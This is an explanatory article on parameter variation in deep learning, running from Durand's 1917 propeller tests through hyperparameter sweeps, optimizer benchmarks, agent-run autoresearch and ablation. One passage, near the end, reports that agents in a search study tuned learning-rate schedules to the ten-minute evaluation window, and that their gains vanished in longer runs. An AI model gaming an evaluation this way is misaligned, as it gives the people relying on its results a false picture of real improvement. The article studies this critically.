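# Ablations, hyperparameter sweeps and scaling fits: parameter variation in deep learning

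## Parameter variation in engineering and in deep learning

Parameter variation is a method of engineering research in which an investigator measures how well a device performs, changes one or more of the quantities that define the device or its operating conditions, and measures again, repeating this until the results cover the range of interest. Engineers have long used it on machines whose behaviour they could not calculate. Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large networks of simple arithmetic units on data, also relies on it heavily. Most of what practitioners know about building networks comes from people training many of them and recording the results.

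Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, defined parameter variation as repeatedly determining the performance of a material, process or device while systematically changing the parameters that define it or its operating conditions. The definition does not require the investigator to explain the results. Walter Vincenti had done this kind of work himself as an aeronautical engineer, before he became a historian. In the 1940s he was in charge of a supersonic wind tunnel, where his group measured a family of 19 related wings, as he described in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001).

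The practice is much older than aviation. John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century English engineer, used it on waterwheels and windmills. *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)* distinguishes three aims in his work: finding the best arrangement, testing a hypothesis, and arriving at maxims. All three also appear in deep learning, sometimes within one paper.

Vincenti's main example is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and E. P. Lesley ran at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926. Nearly every step in these tests has a counterpart in training a neural network.

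### The propeller tests at Stanford

A propeller's efficiency is the fraction of the engine's power that ends up pushing the airplane forward. Builders of ship propellers could draw on long practice and a stock of trial results when they chose a shape. Durand and Lesley set out to supply a similar stock of results for airplane builders, who had none.

Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, described the first round of tests, made in 1917 in a wind tunnel that the university had installed over the previous winter. It is Report 14 of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government body from which NASA later grew. The tests covered 48 wooden models, each three feet across. Five features of their shape varied:

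- the pitch ratio, meaning the distance the blade would advance in one turn if it were screwing through something solid, divided by the diameter: 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9;
- the distribution of pitch, either uniform along the blade or changing from hub to tip;
- the mean width of the blade, 0.15 or 0.20 of the radius;
- the outline, with nearly straight parallel edges or with curved and tapering ones;
- the cross-section, with a flat driving face or an arched ("cambered") one.

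Three values of the first feature and two of each of the other four make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and Durand and Lesley had a model carved for each. They wanted to spread the models fairly evenly over the field of propeller design, as a survey from which later work could start, rather than find the single best propeller.

The experimenters then varied the operating conditions, running each model at a series of rotation speeds with the wind held at roughly 30 or 40 miles an hour. At every speed they recorded the wind speed, the revolutions, the thrust, the torque (the turning force the shaft had to supply) and the density of the air. They read the thrust off a balance and determined the torque from the twist in a spring on the drive shaft. An operator measured the twist by moving a contact round a scale until he heard a click in a telephone receiver.

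Thrust in pounds from a three-foot wooden model is of little use to someone who needs an eight-foot propeller. Durand therefore converted every reading into ratios that do not depend on size. The most important is V/nd, where V is the speed of the air, n the revolutions per second and d the diameter (Durand used capitals, but capital N and D have other meanings in deep learning). It is the distance the airplane moves forward during one turn, counted in propeller diameters. With ρ for the density of the air, T for thrust and Q for torque, the other quantities are

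thrust coefficient = T / (ρV²d²)

torque coefficient = Q / (ρV²d³)

efficiency = TV / (2πnQ)

For each of the 48 models a chart shows these three as curves against V/nd.

Durand included a worked problem that showed how to predict the performance of a propeller without building or flying it. The propeller is eight feet in diameter, has the same shape as model No. 1, and turns 1,200 times a minute on an airplane flying at 72 miles an hour, 3,000 feet up. In feet and seconds, V = 105.6 and n = 20, so V/nd = 105.6 / (20 × 8) = 0.66. At 0.66, the chart for No. 1 gives a thrust coefficient of 0.00685 and a torque coefficient of 0.00097, in Durand's units. Multiplying by the density, the speed and the diameter gives 347 pounds of thrust and 393 pound-feet of torque, which takes about 90 horsepower. The efficiency is 0.742.

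Usually, though, a designer knew the engine's power, its revolutions and the intended airspeed, and wanted the propeller's diameter. For this Durand redrew the data on logarithmic scales, where multiplying two quantities becomes adding two lengths. The designer started at the airspeed, measured upward a length for the power, corrected for air density, stepped off a slanting length for the revolutions, and drew a line parallel to the diameter scale until it met the curve for a given propeller. The length of this line gave the diameter, and the point where it met the curve gave V/nd. A second curve on the same sheet gave the efficiency. By repeating the construction on another model's curve, the designer could compare two shapes for the same job in a few minutes.

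The charts also showed that efficiency rose with pitch ratio over the usual working range. Narrow blades mostly did better than wide ones. Flat-faced blades were clearly more efficient than cambered ones, although the cambered blades absorbed 11 to 35 per cent more power under the same conditions.

One of the rules turned out to be wrong. In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, Durand and Lesley (1919) reported that the zero point of the torque gauge drifted a little during a test. They retested the earlier models with a better check on the zero and found some of the published maximum efficiencies off by 1 to 3 per cent. For model No. 1, a correction of 0.11 foot-pounds to a torque of about 4.4 raised the best efficiency from 0.765 to about 0.785. The first report had put uniform pitch slightly ahead of variable pitch in most pairs, but after the retest variable pitch was slightly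 ahead in most pairs. The other general rankings survived. When two designs differ by a percent or so, an instrument error of the same size can decide which one looks better. The same problem affects comparisons between neural networks.

### Why theory could not replace the tests

Engineers had plenty of propeller theory in 1917. The version that William Rankine began in 1865 treats the propeller as an infinitely thin disc that pushes a frictionless fluid backward, and it relates power, radius and the speed that the disc gives to the fluid. Because the disc has no blades, the theory does not include blade width or the shape of the blade's face, so it could not help designers choose between wide and narrow blades or between flat and arched faces, as they had to do.

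A second theory did deal with blades. William Froude, Stefan Drzewiecki and David Taylor developed it separately between 1878 and 1893. It divides the blade into short slices, calculates the force on each, and adds the forces up. But the force on each slice depends on how the turning propeller moves the surrounding air, and the method has no good way to calculate that motion. Durand used Drzewiecki's method to decide how the pitch should change along the variable-pitch blades. He then tested those blades in the wind tunnel with the rest, and conceded that some other distribution of pitch might do better.

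Durand judged that the force on a propeller depends on far too many variables for anyone to work out a usable formula. In his account, it depends on the propeller's diameter, pitch, outline, blade area, cross-section, hub and surface finish, and on the density and stiffness of the wood. It also depends on the density, viscosity, compressibility and turbulence of the air, and on the speeds of advance and rotation. That makes about fifteen variables, and several, such as outline, are not single numbers.

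Theory could still shorten the list. If two propellers have exactly the same shape, a single length, the diameter, fixes all the others. And since the two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, the remaining quantities can only enter the formula as ratios from which the units have cancelled. Durand found five such ratios. One is V/nd. The others bring in the viscosity of the air, the speed of sound, and the stiffness and density of the blade. He showed that a small model and a large propeller cannot agree on all five at once, argued that the effects of viscosity, compressibility and bending were usually small, and dropped them. What remained was

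T = ρV²d² × f(V/nd)

where f is some function that depends on the shape of the propeller. This is as far as the theory went. It told Durand that thrust, suitably scaled, would fall on one curve for each shape, and it gave him no means of calculating the curve. So he measured it, 48 times over. The thrust curve on each chart is a graph of f for one shape.

Dropping the other ratios was a gamble, and Durand wrote that its justification had to come from experience, since abstract reasoning could not provide it. The tunnel allowed a partial check. Four propellers of the same shape, with diameters of 30, 36, 42 and 48 inches, gave nearly the same coefficients at the same V/nd. (The 36-inch one came out slightly high, apparently because its shape was slightly off.)

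### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the kind of network most relevant to the methods below, the input is text split into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each identified by a number. The sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by some of the weights and applies a few other simple operations. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are, and what happens inside them. Most large language models use some version of the transformer architecture. The model size, N, is the number of trainable weights.

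The weights start out as random numbers, so the network's predictions are useless at first. To train the network, a program runs a batch of text through it and compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how much the prediction error would change for a slight increase in each weight. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next batch. A training run is the whole process from random weights to finished model, often many thousands of these steps.

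The loss measures the model's error. For each token, the program computes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. The loss is the average of these values. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8. One that gave the right token a probability of one in ten every time would have a loss of about 2.3. A lower loss is better. Researchers normally compute it on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising its training data.

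The number of tokens a model trains on is D. Together N and D determine, to a good approximation, how much arithmetic the training takes. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network. Calculating the gradient costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, so the training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is

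C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take three and a half days. With ten times the weights and ten times the tokens, the same chip would take nearly a year. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough for planning.

Besides the architecture and the data, the experimenter must choose settings for the training procedure. A setting that the experimenter fixes, and that training does not learn, is called a hyperparameter. Training is usually most sensitive to the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. If it is too high, the loss fluctuates or shoots upward and the run fails. If it is too low, the tokens run out before the weights have moved far enough. The batch size is the amount of text used for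 each step. A larger batch gives a steadier gradient but leaves fewer steps for the same D. With batches of 500,000 tokens, the 20 billion tokens above allow 40,000 steps. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The simplest rule subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weight. Adam, a very common choice, also rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients.

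The last setting is the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed slightly changes the final loss, and the spread in loss across seeds is called seed noise.

In machine learning, "parameter" usually means a weight, which the training program adjusts, but in Vincenti's phrase "parameter variation" it means something the experimenter changes. "Design variable" is a safer name for the second meaning, and it covers architecture, data and training settings.

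### Propellers and networks, item by item

| In the propeller tests | In deep learning |
|---|---|
| Blade shape: pitch, width, outline, section | Architecture: the number, width and type of layers |
| Operating conditions: wind speed, revolutions | Training settings: learning rate, batch size, optimizer |
| Three-foot model in a wind tunnel | Small training run |
| Efficiency | Loss |
| Chart of efficiency against V/nd | Curve of loss against training tokens, compute or model size |
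| Drift in the torque gauge | Seed noise |

Designers choose a propeller's blade shape or a neural network's architecture on paper, and they can test only a few of the possible designs. Durand and Lesley tested two blade widths, so a designer who wanted a third width had to guess how it would perform. Someone choosing the number of layers in a transformer has to make the same kind of guess about untested depths.

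Changing a training setting generally takes more work than changing an operating condition. Once a propeller was built, Durand and Lesley could run it at another speed within minutes, taking between 10 and 20 readings in a test at about a minute each. A network has to be trained before its performance is worth measuring, and the learning rate helps determine what its weights become. Testing a new learning rate therefore generally requires a new run from random weights, which gives only one point on the chart.

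Engineers test wind-tunnel models, and researchers train small networks, because full-scale trials are difficult or expensive. In *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*, David Taylor, of the blade theory and by then secretary of the NACA, pointed to the difficulty of performance tests in free flight and to how little room for error an aircraft allowed. With networks the main obstacle is cost. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND for N weights and D tokens, so a run with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the tokens costs about a hundredth as much. Researchers call a small network a proxy model when they train it to predict how a choice will turn out in a large one. Whether the small version predicts the large one is a separate question in both fields. Durand and Lesley (1926) examined it in *Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, using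 five full-sized propellers on a real airplane.

Two kinds of plot in deep learning resemble the efficiency chart. The first shows the loss falling during a single training run as the number of tokens grows, and practitioners watch it to see whether the run is going well. The second shows the final losses of many separate runs against their model size or training compute. It serves the same purpose as Durand's charts, because a builder can extend the curve to a size that nobody has trained yet and read off an expected loss. A formula fitted to this second kind of curve is called a scaling law.

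Deep learning lacks a predictive theory in the sense that nobody can calculate from first principles the loss that a given architecture, body of text and list of training settings will reach, though calculus gives the gradient and anyone can estimate a run's compute before it starts. Scaling laws do forecast losses, sometimes closely, but their constants come from finished training runs, much as Durand's f came from tunnel tests.

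## Choosing training settings by sweep

After choosing an architecture and training text, practitioners still have to set a learning rate, a batch size and often a dozen other hyperparameters. No theory supplies good values, so they run a sweep, which is a set of training runs that differ only in the values of chosen hyperparameters. They then keep the values that give the lowest loss on held-out text.

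Before the first run, the experimenter decides which hyperparameters to vary, over what range and at what spacing, how to search among the combinations, and how many runs to do. Careless choices here led several published papers to report that a new optimizer was twice as fast as the old one when most of the difference came from tuning.

### Ranges and spacing

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, set up a sweep that shows the usual choices. Their network is a transformer of about 50 million weights, and each run trains it for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). They had a program read the training script and collect every hyperparameter that the script set near the top, which gave 14. They then chose the ranges by hand. Five of them were:

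| Hyperparameter | Range | Spacing | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for the weight matrices | 0.005 to 0.2 | logarithmic | 0.04 |
| Tokens per batch | 65,536 to 2,097,152 | logarithmic | 524,288 |
| Number of layers | 4 to 24 | even | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0 to 0.5 | even | 0.2 |
| Warm-up, as a share of the run | 0 to 0.3 | even | 0 |

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Warm-up is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises to its full value.

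The learning rate multiplies every update, so going from 0.005 to 0.01 matters roughly as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2. The range in the table contains a little over five such doublings. Of values drawn evenly between 0.005 and 0.2, about half would be above 0.1 and only one in thirteen would be below 0.02. Logarithmic spacing gives each doubling the same share of the values. Five values spaced this way are 0.005, 0.013, 0.032, 0.08 and 0.2, each about two and a half times the one before. Weight decay and warm-up need even spacing because their ranges include zero, which has no logarithm.

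When the runs finish, the experimenter checks whether the best value lies at the edge of the range. If the best of those five learning rates is 0.2, the loss was still improving at the highest value tested. The true best may well be higher, so the experimenter has to extend the range until the best value has worse values on both sides. Some ranges can't be extended, however. Warm-up, for example, can't be shorter than zero, which is already its starting value in the table.

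Memory also limits which settings can be used. A deep network with a large batch may need more memory than the GPU has, and the run then crashes without returning a loss. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as a score of 100, when real scores were close to 1, so that the search methods would avoid such settings. Their scores are in bits per byte, which measures the same prediction error as the loss but uses base-2 logarithms and averages over bytes of text instead of tokens.

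### Settings to study, to re-tune and to hold fixed

Most sweeps are meant to answer a comparative question, such as whether 12 layers work better than 8. *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a guide hosted by Google, sorts hyperparameters by their role in the comparison. "Scientific" hyperparameters are those whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. "Nuisance" hyperparameters are of no interest in themselves, but the experimenter has to re-tune them for each value of the scientific ones to keep the comparison fair. "Fixed" hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusion holds only for that value.

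In a comparison of two optimizers, the choice of optimizer is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, since a rate that suits one optimizer may be far too low for the other. The number of layers can stay fixed, as long as the result isn't later applied to a much deeper network. *Tips & Tricks for Training Neural Networks*, a short digest of the guide, explains that an optimizer's own settings are nearly always nuisance hyperparameters because their best values depend on the architecture, the batch size and the number of steps.

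Comparing three batch sizes fairly, with five learning rates tried for each, takes 15 runs, while a careless comparison that doesn't re-tune the learning rate takes three. Tuning a second nuisance hyperparameter over five values raises the total to 75. Experimenters are therefore tempted to hold nuisance hyperparameters fixed.

At the time, little of this was written down. The *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* opened by complaining about the "astonishing amount of toil and guesswork" in the field and about papers that glossed over the process behind their final results. It offered its division as working advice, and Google's page on the playbook acknowledges that its authors do not know the optimal recipe.

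### What a grid costs

The simplest search tries every combination. Durand and Lesley did this with their 48 propellers. It works with five features at two or three values each, and soon becomes hopeless beyond that. Six hyperparameters at five values each make

5⁶ = 15,625 runs.

At five minutes each, the runs would occupy one GPU for 54 days. If each took three and a half days, as training a billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens might, they would occupy it for about 150 years. A seventh hyperparameter would multiply either time by five.

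Often only a few hyperparameters matter much in a given problem, so much of this money is spent on repetition. If only two of the six matter, the 15,625 runs cover just 25 different combinations of those two, with 625 runs for each.

Coordinate descent needs far fewer runs because it changes one hyperparameter at a time. The experimenter tries all five values of the learning rate, keeps the best, does the same for the batch size, and so on through the list. One pass over six hyperparameters takes about 25 runs. Further passes are usually necessary, because changing the batch size may change the best learning rate. The procedure can also stop too early, when no single change helps but changing two hyperparameters together would help a good deal.

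### Random search

In random search, the computer draws a value for each hyperparameter independently from its range, trains a network with those values, records the loss, and repeats. After 60 trials, it has tested 60 different learning rates and 60 different weight decays, whereas the grid would have tested five of each.

A short calculation tells the experimenter how many trials to buy. Consider the best 5 per cent of all the combinations that the computer might draw. One random trial misses this region with probability 0.95, and 60 independent trials all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. The chance that at least one lands inside is therefore

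1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954.

The calculation does not depend on the number of hyperparameters, so 60 trials give the same chance with six hyperparameters as with sixteen. Reaching the best 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials.

The guarantee concerns only the best 5 per cent of the space, and if the ranges are wide and good settings are rare, nearly all of that 5 per cent may have losses well above the lowest achievable one. Ferreira and colleagues ran random search three times, with 24 hours of GPU time per run. It averaged 568 trials per run, which makes it 99.7 per cent likely to hit the best 1 per cent of the space. Yet its best score averaged 0.9873 (lower is better), not much better than the 0.991 of the default settings, while the better methods reached about 0.977. More than half of its trials crashed for lack of memory.

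One large practical advantage of random search is that no trial depends on another, so a lab with 60 GPUs can run 60 trials at once.

### Bayesian optimisation

Random search learns nothing from its own results. Bayesian optimisation uses the finished runs to decide where to look next:

1. Run a handful of random trials.
2. Fit a statistical model, the surrogate, to the results. For any untried combination of settings, it predicts the loss and how uncertain that prediction is.
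3. Score many untried combinations with a rule, the acquisition function, that weighs a low predicted loss against uncertainty.
4. Train a network with the highest-scoring combination.
5. Add the result to the record, refit the surrogate, and go back to step 3 until the budget is gone.

A common rule for step 3 is expected improvement. If L* is the lowest loss so far and L(x) the unknown loss at settings x, it is

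EI(x) = average of max(0, L* − L(x)),

where the average runs over the losses that the surrogate considers possible at x. Suppose that L* is 3.00. At settings A the surrogate predicts 2.99 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and at settings B it predicts 3.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, expected improvement is about 0.010 for A and 0.015 for B. The search tries B next. Its predicted loss is worse than one already in hand, but the surrogate knows so little about B that it could turn out much better.

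Surrogates come in several kinds. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into a good group and the rest, estimates each group's density across the search space, and proposes settings where the good group's density is high relative to the other's. SMAC's surrogate averages the predictions of many decision trees. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that uses no surrogate. It samples new trials from a distribution around a central point, then shifts and reshapes the distribution according to which trials did well.

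TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all beat random search by a wide margin in the 24-hour test. Their best scores averaged 0.9768, 0.9778 and 0.9785 respectively. With only three repetitions each, and a spread of 0.002 to 0.004 between repetitions, these differences are too small to rank the three methods. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the advantage over the weaker methods to avoiding crashes. Only 11 per cent of TPE's trials ran out of memory.

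Each proposal depends on earlier results, so the runs cannot all start together and the experimenter has to wait. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of the tuning guide, suggests Bayesian tools for the final round of tuning, after the experimenter has learned from earlier sweeps which hyperparameters matter and over what ranges.

### Unequal tuning and the race to beat AdamW

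For years the default optimizer for language models has been AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Papers proposing a replacement have typically claimed that it reaches the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Few labs switched, although a real twofold speedup would save a lot of money when training a large model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that researchers had tuned their own optimizers carefully and AdamW hardly at all.

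Several of the papers took their AdamW baseline from the settings that OpenAI published in 2020 for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues re-tuned only the learning rate on a model of 100 million weights, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore have appeared up to twice as fast as the old baseline without being any better than AdamW.

Giving every optimizer identical settings does not make a comparison fair. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. In the terms of Google's guide, the papers had treated a nuisance hyperparameter as a fixed one.

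Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternative optimizers by the same procedure. They trained transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights on one, two, four or eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data. That amount, named after a 2022 model, is a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight.

For the smaller settings they ran coordinate descent, starting each optimizer near the values its inventors recommended. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid of values, holding the others at their current best, and accepted a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change met this threshold. AdamW had eight hyperparameters, including the learning rate, weight decay, warm-up and batch size. One AdamW search started at a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 steps lowered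 the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch from 256 sequences to 128 lowered it to 3.263. Further changes left the loss unchanged to three decimal places.

They did this for every optimizer in six combinations of model size and data. Then they dropped from the sweep every hyperparameter for which a single value stayed close to the best in all six. This left four to re-tune for AdamW and only the learning rate for Muon, one of the strongest challengers. They tuned the remaining hyperparameters in six more combinations. At 1.2 billion weights even this shorter sweep took too much compute, so they fitted formulas that predict the best settings from model size and amount of data. A full sweep of AdamW at this size, with the smallest amount of data, improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

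To turn losses into speeds, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at each model size,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are constants. The curve gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match a challenger's loss. If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW's curve reaches it at 13 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.3.

The highest speed-up was 1.4, well short of 2, on the 130-million-weight model. The best performers were Muon, Soap and Kron, which multiply the gradient of each weight matrix by another matrix, whereas AdamW and its relatives rescale every weight separately. Their advantage shrank to about 1.3 on the middle sizes and 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights, where it also no longer appeared on tests of what the models could do. After training on eight times the Chinchilla amount, the largest AdamW model averaged 67.15 per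 cent over ten benchmarks and the Muon one 66.98.

A speed-up of 1.1 in tokens is less than 1.1 in time, because the matrix multiplications add work to every step. Wen and colleagues put this overhead at under 10 per cent in a good implementation. An overhead close to 10 per cent would cancel nearly all of the gain.

Loss curves for different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, so the optimizer that is ahead halfway through may not finish ahead. A baseline can also be misleading even when it has been tuned. The paper introducing Sophia, one of the ten challengers, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. With shuffled text, Sophia showed no significant speed-up on models below half a billion weights. The Soap paper, which swept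 its baseline independently, claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, the closest of the claims to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, produced a partly different ranking. According to Wen and colleagues, both studies found that weight decay matters and that Mars, a refinement of AdamW, beats AdamW itself. But Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars and AdEMAMix, another refinement of AdamW, above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size. Semenov's group did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix work by averaging out noise. The batch sizes probably differed because of hardware. Semenov's group had up to eight GPUs, while Wen's had 128 of Google's own chips,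 which sit partly idle unless the batch is large. At larger scale the groups also used different learning rates, 0.001 to 0.002 in one study and 0.004 to 0.008 in the other. This explanation comes from only one of the two groups, but it is plausible. If it is right, each ranking holds for its own range of batch sizes.

How Muon compares with AdamW in very large models is less clear. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs, none above 1.2 billion weights, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Yet the developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, trained it with a variant of Muon. They may know something that small runs cannot show, or they may value Muon for other reasons. There is strong evidence for the narrower claim that most of Muon's advertised factor of two came from weak baselines.

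### Sweeps run by AI agents

In March 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that uses a language model as an agent to run the sweep. The agent reads a 630-line training script, edits it, trains a small network for a fixed time (typically five minutes), and checks the score on held-out text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it undoes the edit and tries another. The agent can change anything in the script, including the architecture, so the search isn't limited to preset ranges.

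In one overnight run, 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, as VentureBeat reported in *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch*. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported about 700 experiments and 20 improvements from a two-day run on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger network, still small by industry standards, and the time it needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent. The combined gains therefore held at a larger size, but this does not show that each of the 20 edits helped. Among 700 tries, some edits will score well through seed noise alone, and a rule that keeps whatever scores best will keep a few of them.

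Critics objected that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, a family of methods that automate the choice of settings and architectures. He replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Ferreira and colleagues tested part of this claim on Karpathy's task, giving every method equal GPU time.

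| Search method | Best score, mean of three repetitions | Spread | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| TPE, 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent, 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent editing code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

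Lower scores are better. Qwen3.5-27B is a mid-sized open model, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models when the test took place. The agent that could only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters did worse than random search. It made only tiny changes and stayed close to the default settings, so it rarely crashed. Agents that edited the code did much better. Ferreira and colleagues say that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the gap was 0.0002 and the spreads were ten times that size, so the result looks like a tie. They also didn't count the language models' inference time, which favors the agents.

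The best result came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES ran the search, but on 30 per cent of trials the language model received CMA-ES's internal state and could override its next proposal. When Qwen3.5-27B had this role on 80 per cent of trials, the hybrid ended at 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

However, agents did better than TPE in a study with newer models and a wider task. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, set nine goals on the same kind of small network, such as finding the fewest weights or the shortest training time that still reaches 1.05 bits per byte. Each search got 100 experiments of up to ten minutes. Six kinds of agent running on Claude Opus 5 all ranked above TPE overall. TPE cut the number of weights from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, while the agents cut it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. TPE cut training time from 600 seconds to 510, while the agents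 cut it to between 210 and 270.

However, TPE could only adjust a predefined list of hyperparameters, while the agents rewrote the program. One way they saved weights was to store a single block of layers and apply it eight times, which no value of any listed setting does. So the result does not contradict the earlier one. A classical method finds the answer efficiently when the list of settings contains it, and an agent is useful when it doesn't. Organising agents in more elaborate ways added little. A plain agent that made one change at a time, much like Karpathy's, came second both with Opus 5 and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several systems with teams of agents or trees of hypotheses.

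Chen and colleagues also checked whether the gains lasted. They trained six winning programs from the ten-minute searches from scratch for an hour, alongside the unmodified program. Four of them lost their lead between about the 42nd and the 51st minute, and all six finished behind. The original reached 0.9295 bits per byte, and the six ended between 0.9365 and 0.9765. In two of the programs the learning rate had dropped to its minimum, or to zero, by the 27th minute, so they could learn little or nothing afterwards. The agents had tuned the schedule to a ten-minute run, which the rules rewarded. The ideas were still useful in longer runs. A new search that drew on them but tested them in one-hour runs reached 0.9112 with a network of the original size.

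### What record of reasons a search leaves

A classical search leaves a table of settings and scores but no reasons for its choices, because it had none beyond its arithmetic. Human experimenters usually had reasons but, as Google's guide complained, seldom wrote them down. An agent works in words, so one might hope for a better record.

The records so far contain little explanation of why changes helped. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes how autoresearch saves every experiment as a commit, an entry in the code's version history, which later experiments can build on. A chart of 83 experiments, which Garry's List reproduced in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, labels each of the 15 kept changes with a phrase, such as "halve total batch 524K→262K (more steps)". The only explanation given for that change is "more steps". This is a sensible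 guess, because a smaller batch allows more steps in five minutes, but nobody tested it, for example by changing the batch size while holding the number of steps constant.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira and colleagues asked their code-editing agents for one line on what they had changed and why. They told the agent that chose values for 14 settings to return only the values, with "no explanation". The full logs of prompts and answers are about 12 gigabytes and, according to the project page, are available only on request, because future models might otherwise train on them and score artificially well on the same task.

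Some systems keep a fuller record of past runs. In *OPTScientist* (2026), several agents search for new optimizers and share a memory of earlier candidates, their results, how they failed, and written criticism from a reviewer agent. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents keep a playbook of lessons. The playbook helped explain one poor search, in which a small model ran 33 experiments with a faulty conversion to bits per byte and got scores from zero to infinity. The model identified the mistake and recorded it in its playbook only after it had used up its experiment budget.

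Even a full record of this kind shows only what the agent expected and what then happened. The search often makes it impossible to tell whether the result came about for the reason the agent expected. In one of the hybrid searches, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer, a batch of 133,143 tokens split into groups of 61 sequences, and a learning rate of 0.208 for one set of weights. The language model replaced these with short-range attention, 131,072 tokens, groups of 64 and a rate of 0.3, and the trial set a new best score. Ferreira and colleagues credit the model's knowledge of transformers and of the hardware, which works best with powers of two. That may be right, but four settings changed at once, and finding out which of them mattered would require changing them back one at a time and retraining the network for each.

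## Testing components by ablation

A sweep finds good values for settings that every version of a network must have, such as a learning rate. Developers must also choose which components to include, such as an extra term in the loss, a cheaper form of attention, or a rule that drops some of the training problems. An ablation measures what a component contributes by training the system with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results.

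The word "ablation" comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue. Physiologists removed parts of animals' brains to learn what those parts did. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computer programs in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, published in 1975. Engineers had built each part of a speech program for a known purpose, but they could not tell how much it added to overall performance. They could find out by removing the part and running the rest, provided that the program could still run without it, though somewhat less well.

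Deep learning researchers usually perform an ablation by changing the design and training a new network from random weights, whereas neuroscientists damage a brain that has already learned. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) considered the usual deep learning method closer to a parameter search than to a biological ablation, and used the biological approach on trained networks. The two procedures can give different results. The layers of a trained network have adapted to one another, so removing one may ruin the output even if a network trained without that layer would have done just as well. A designer wants to know how the network would perform if it had never had the layer, which requires training a new network for each test.

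Some components, such as the optimizer or the method of averaging errors, can't be left out, so the experimenter replaces them with older or simpler versions.

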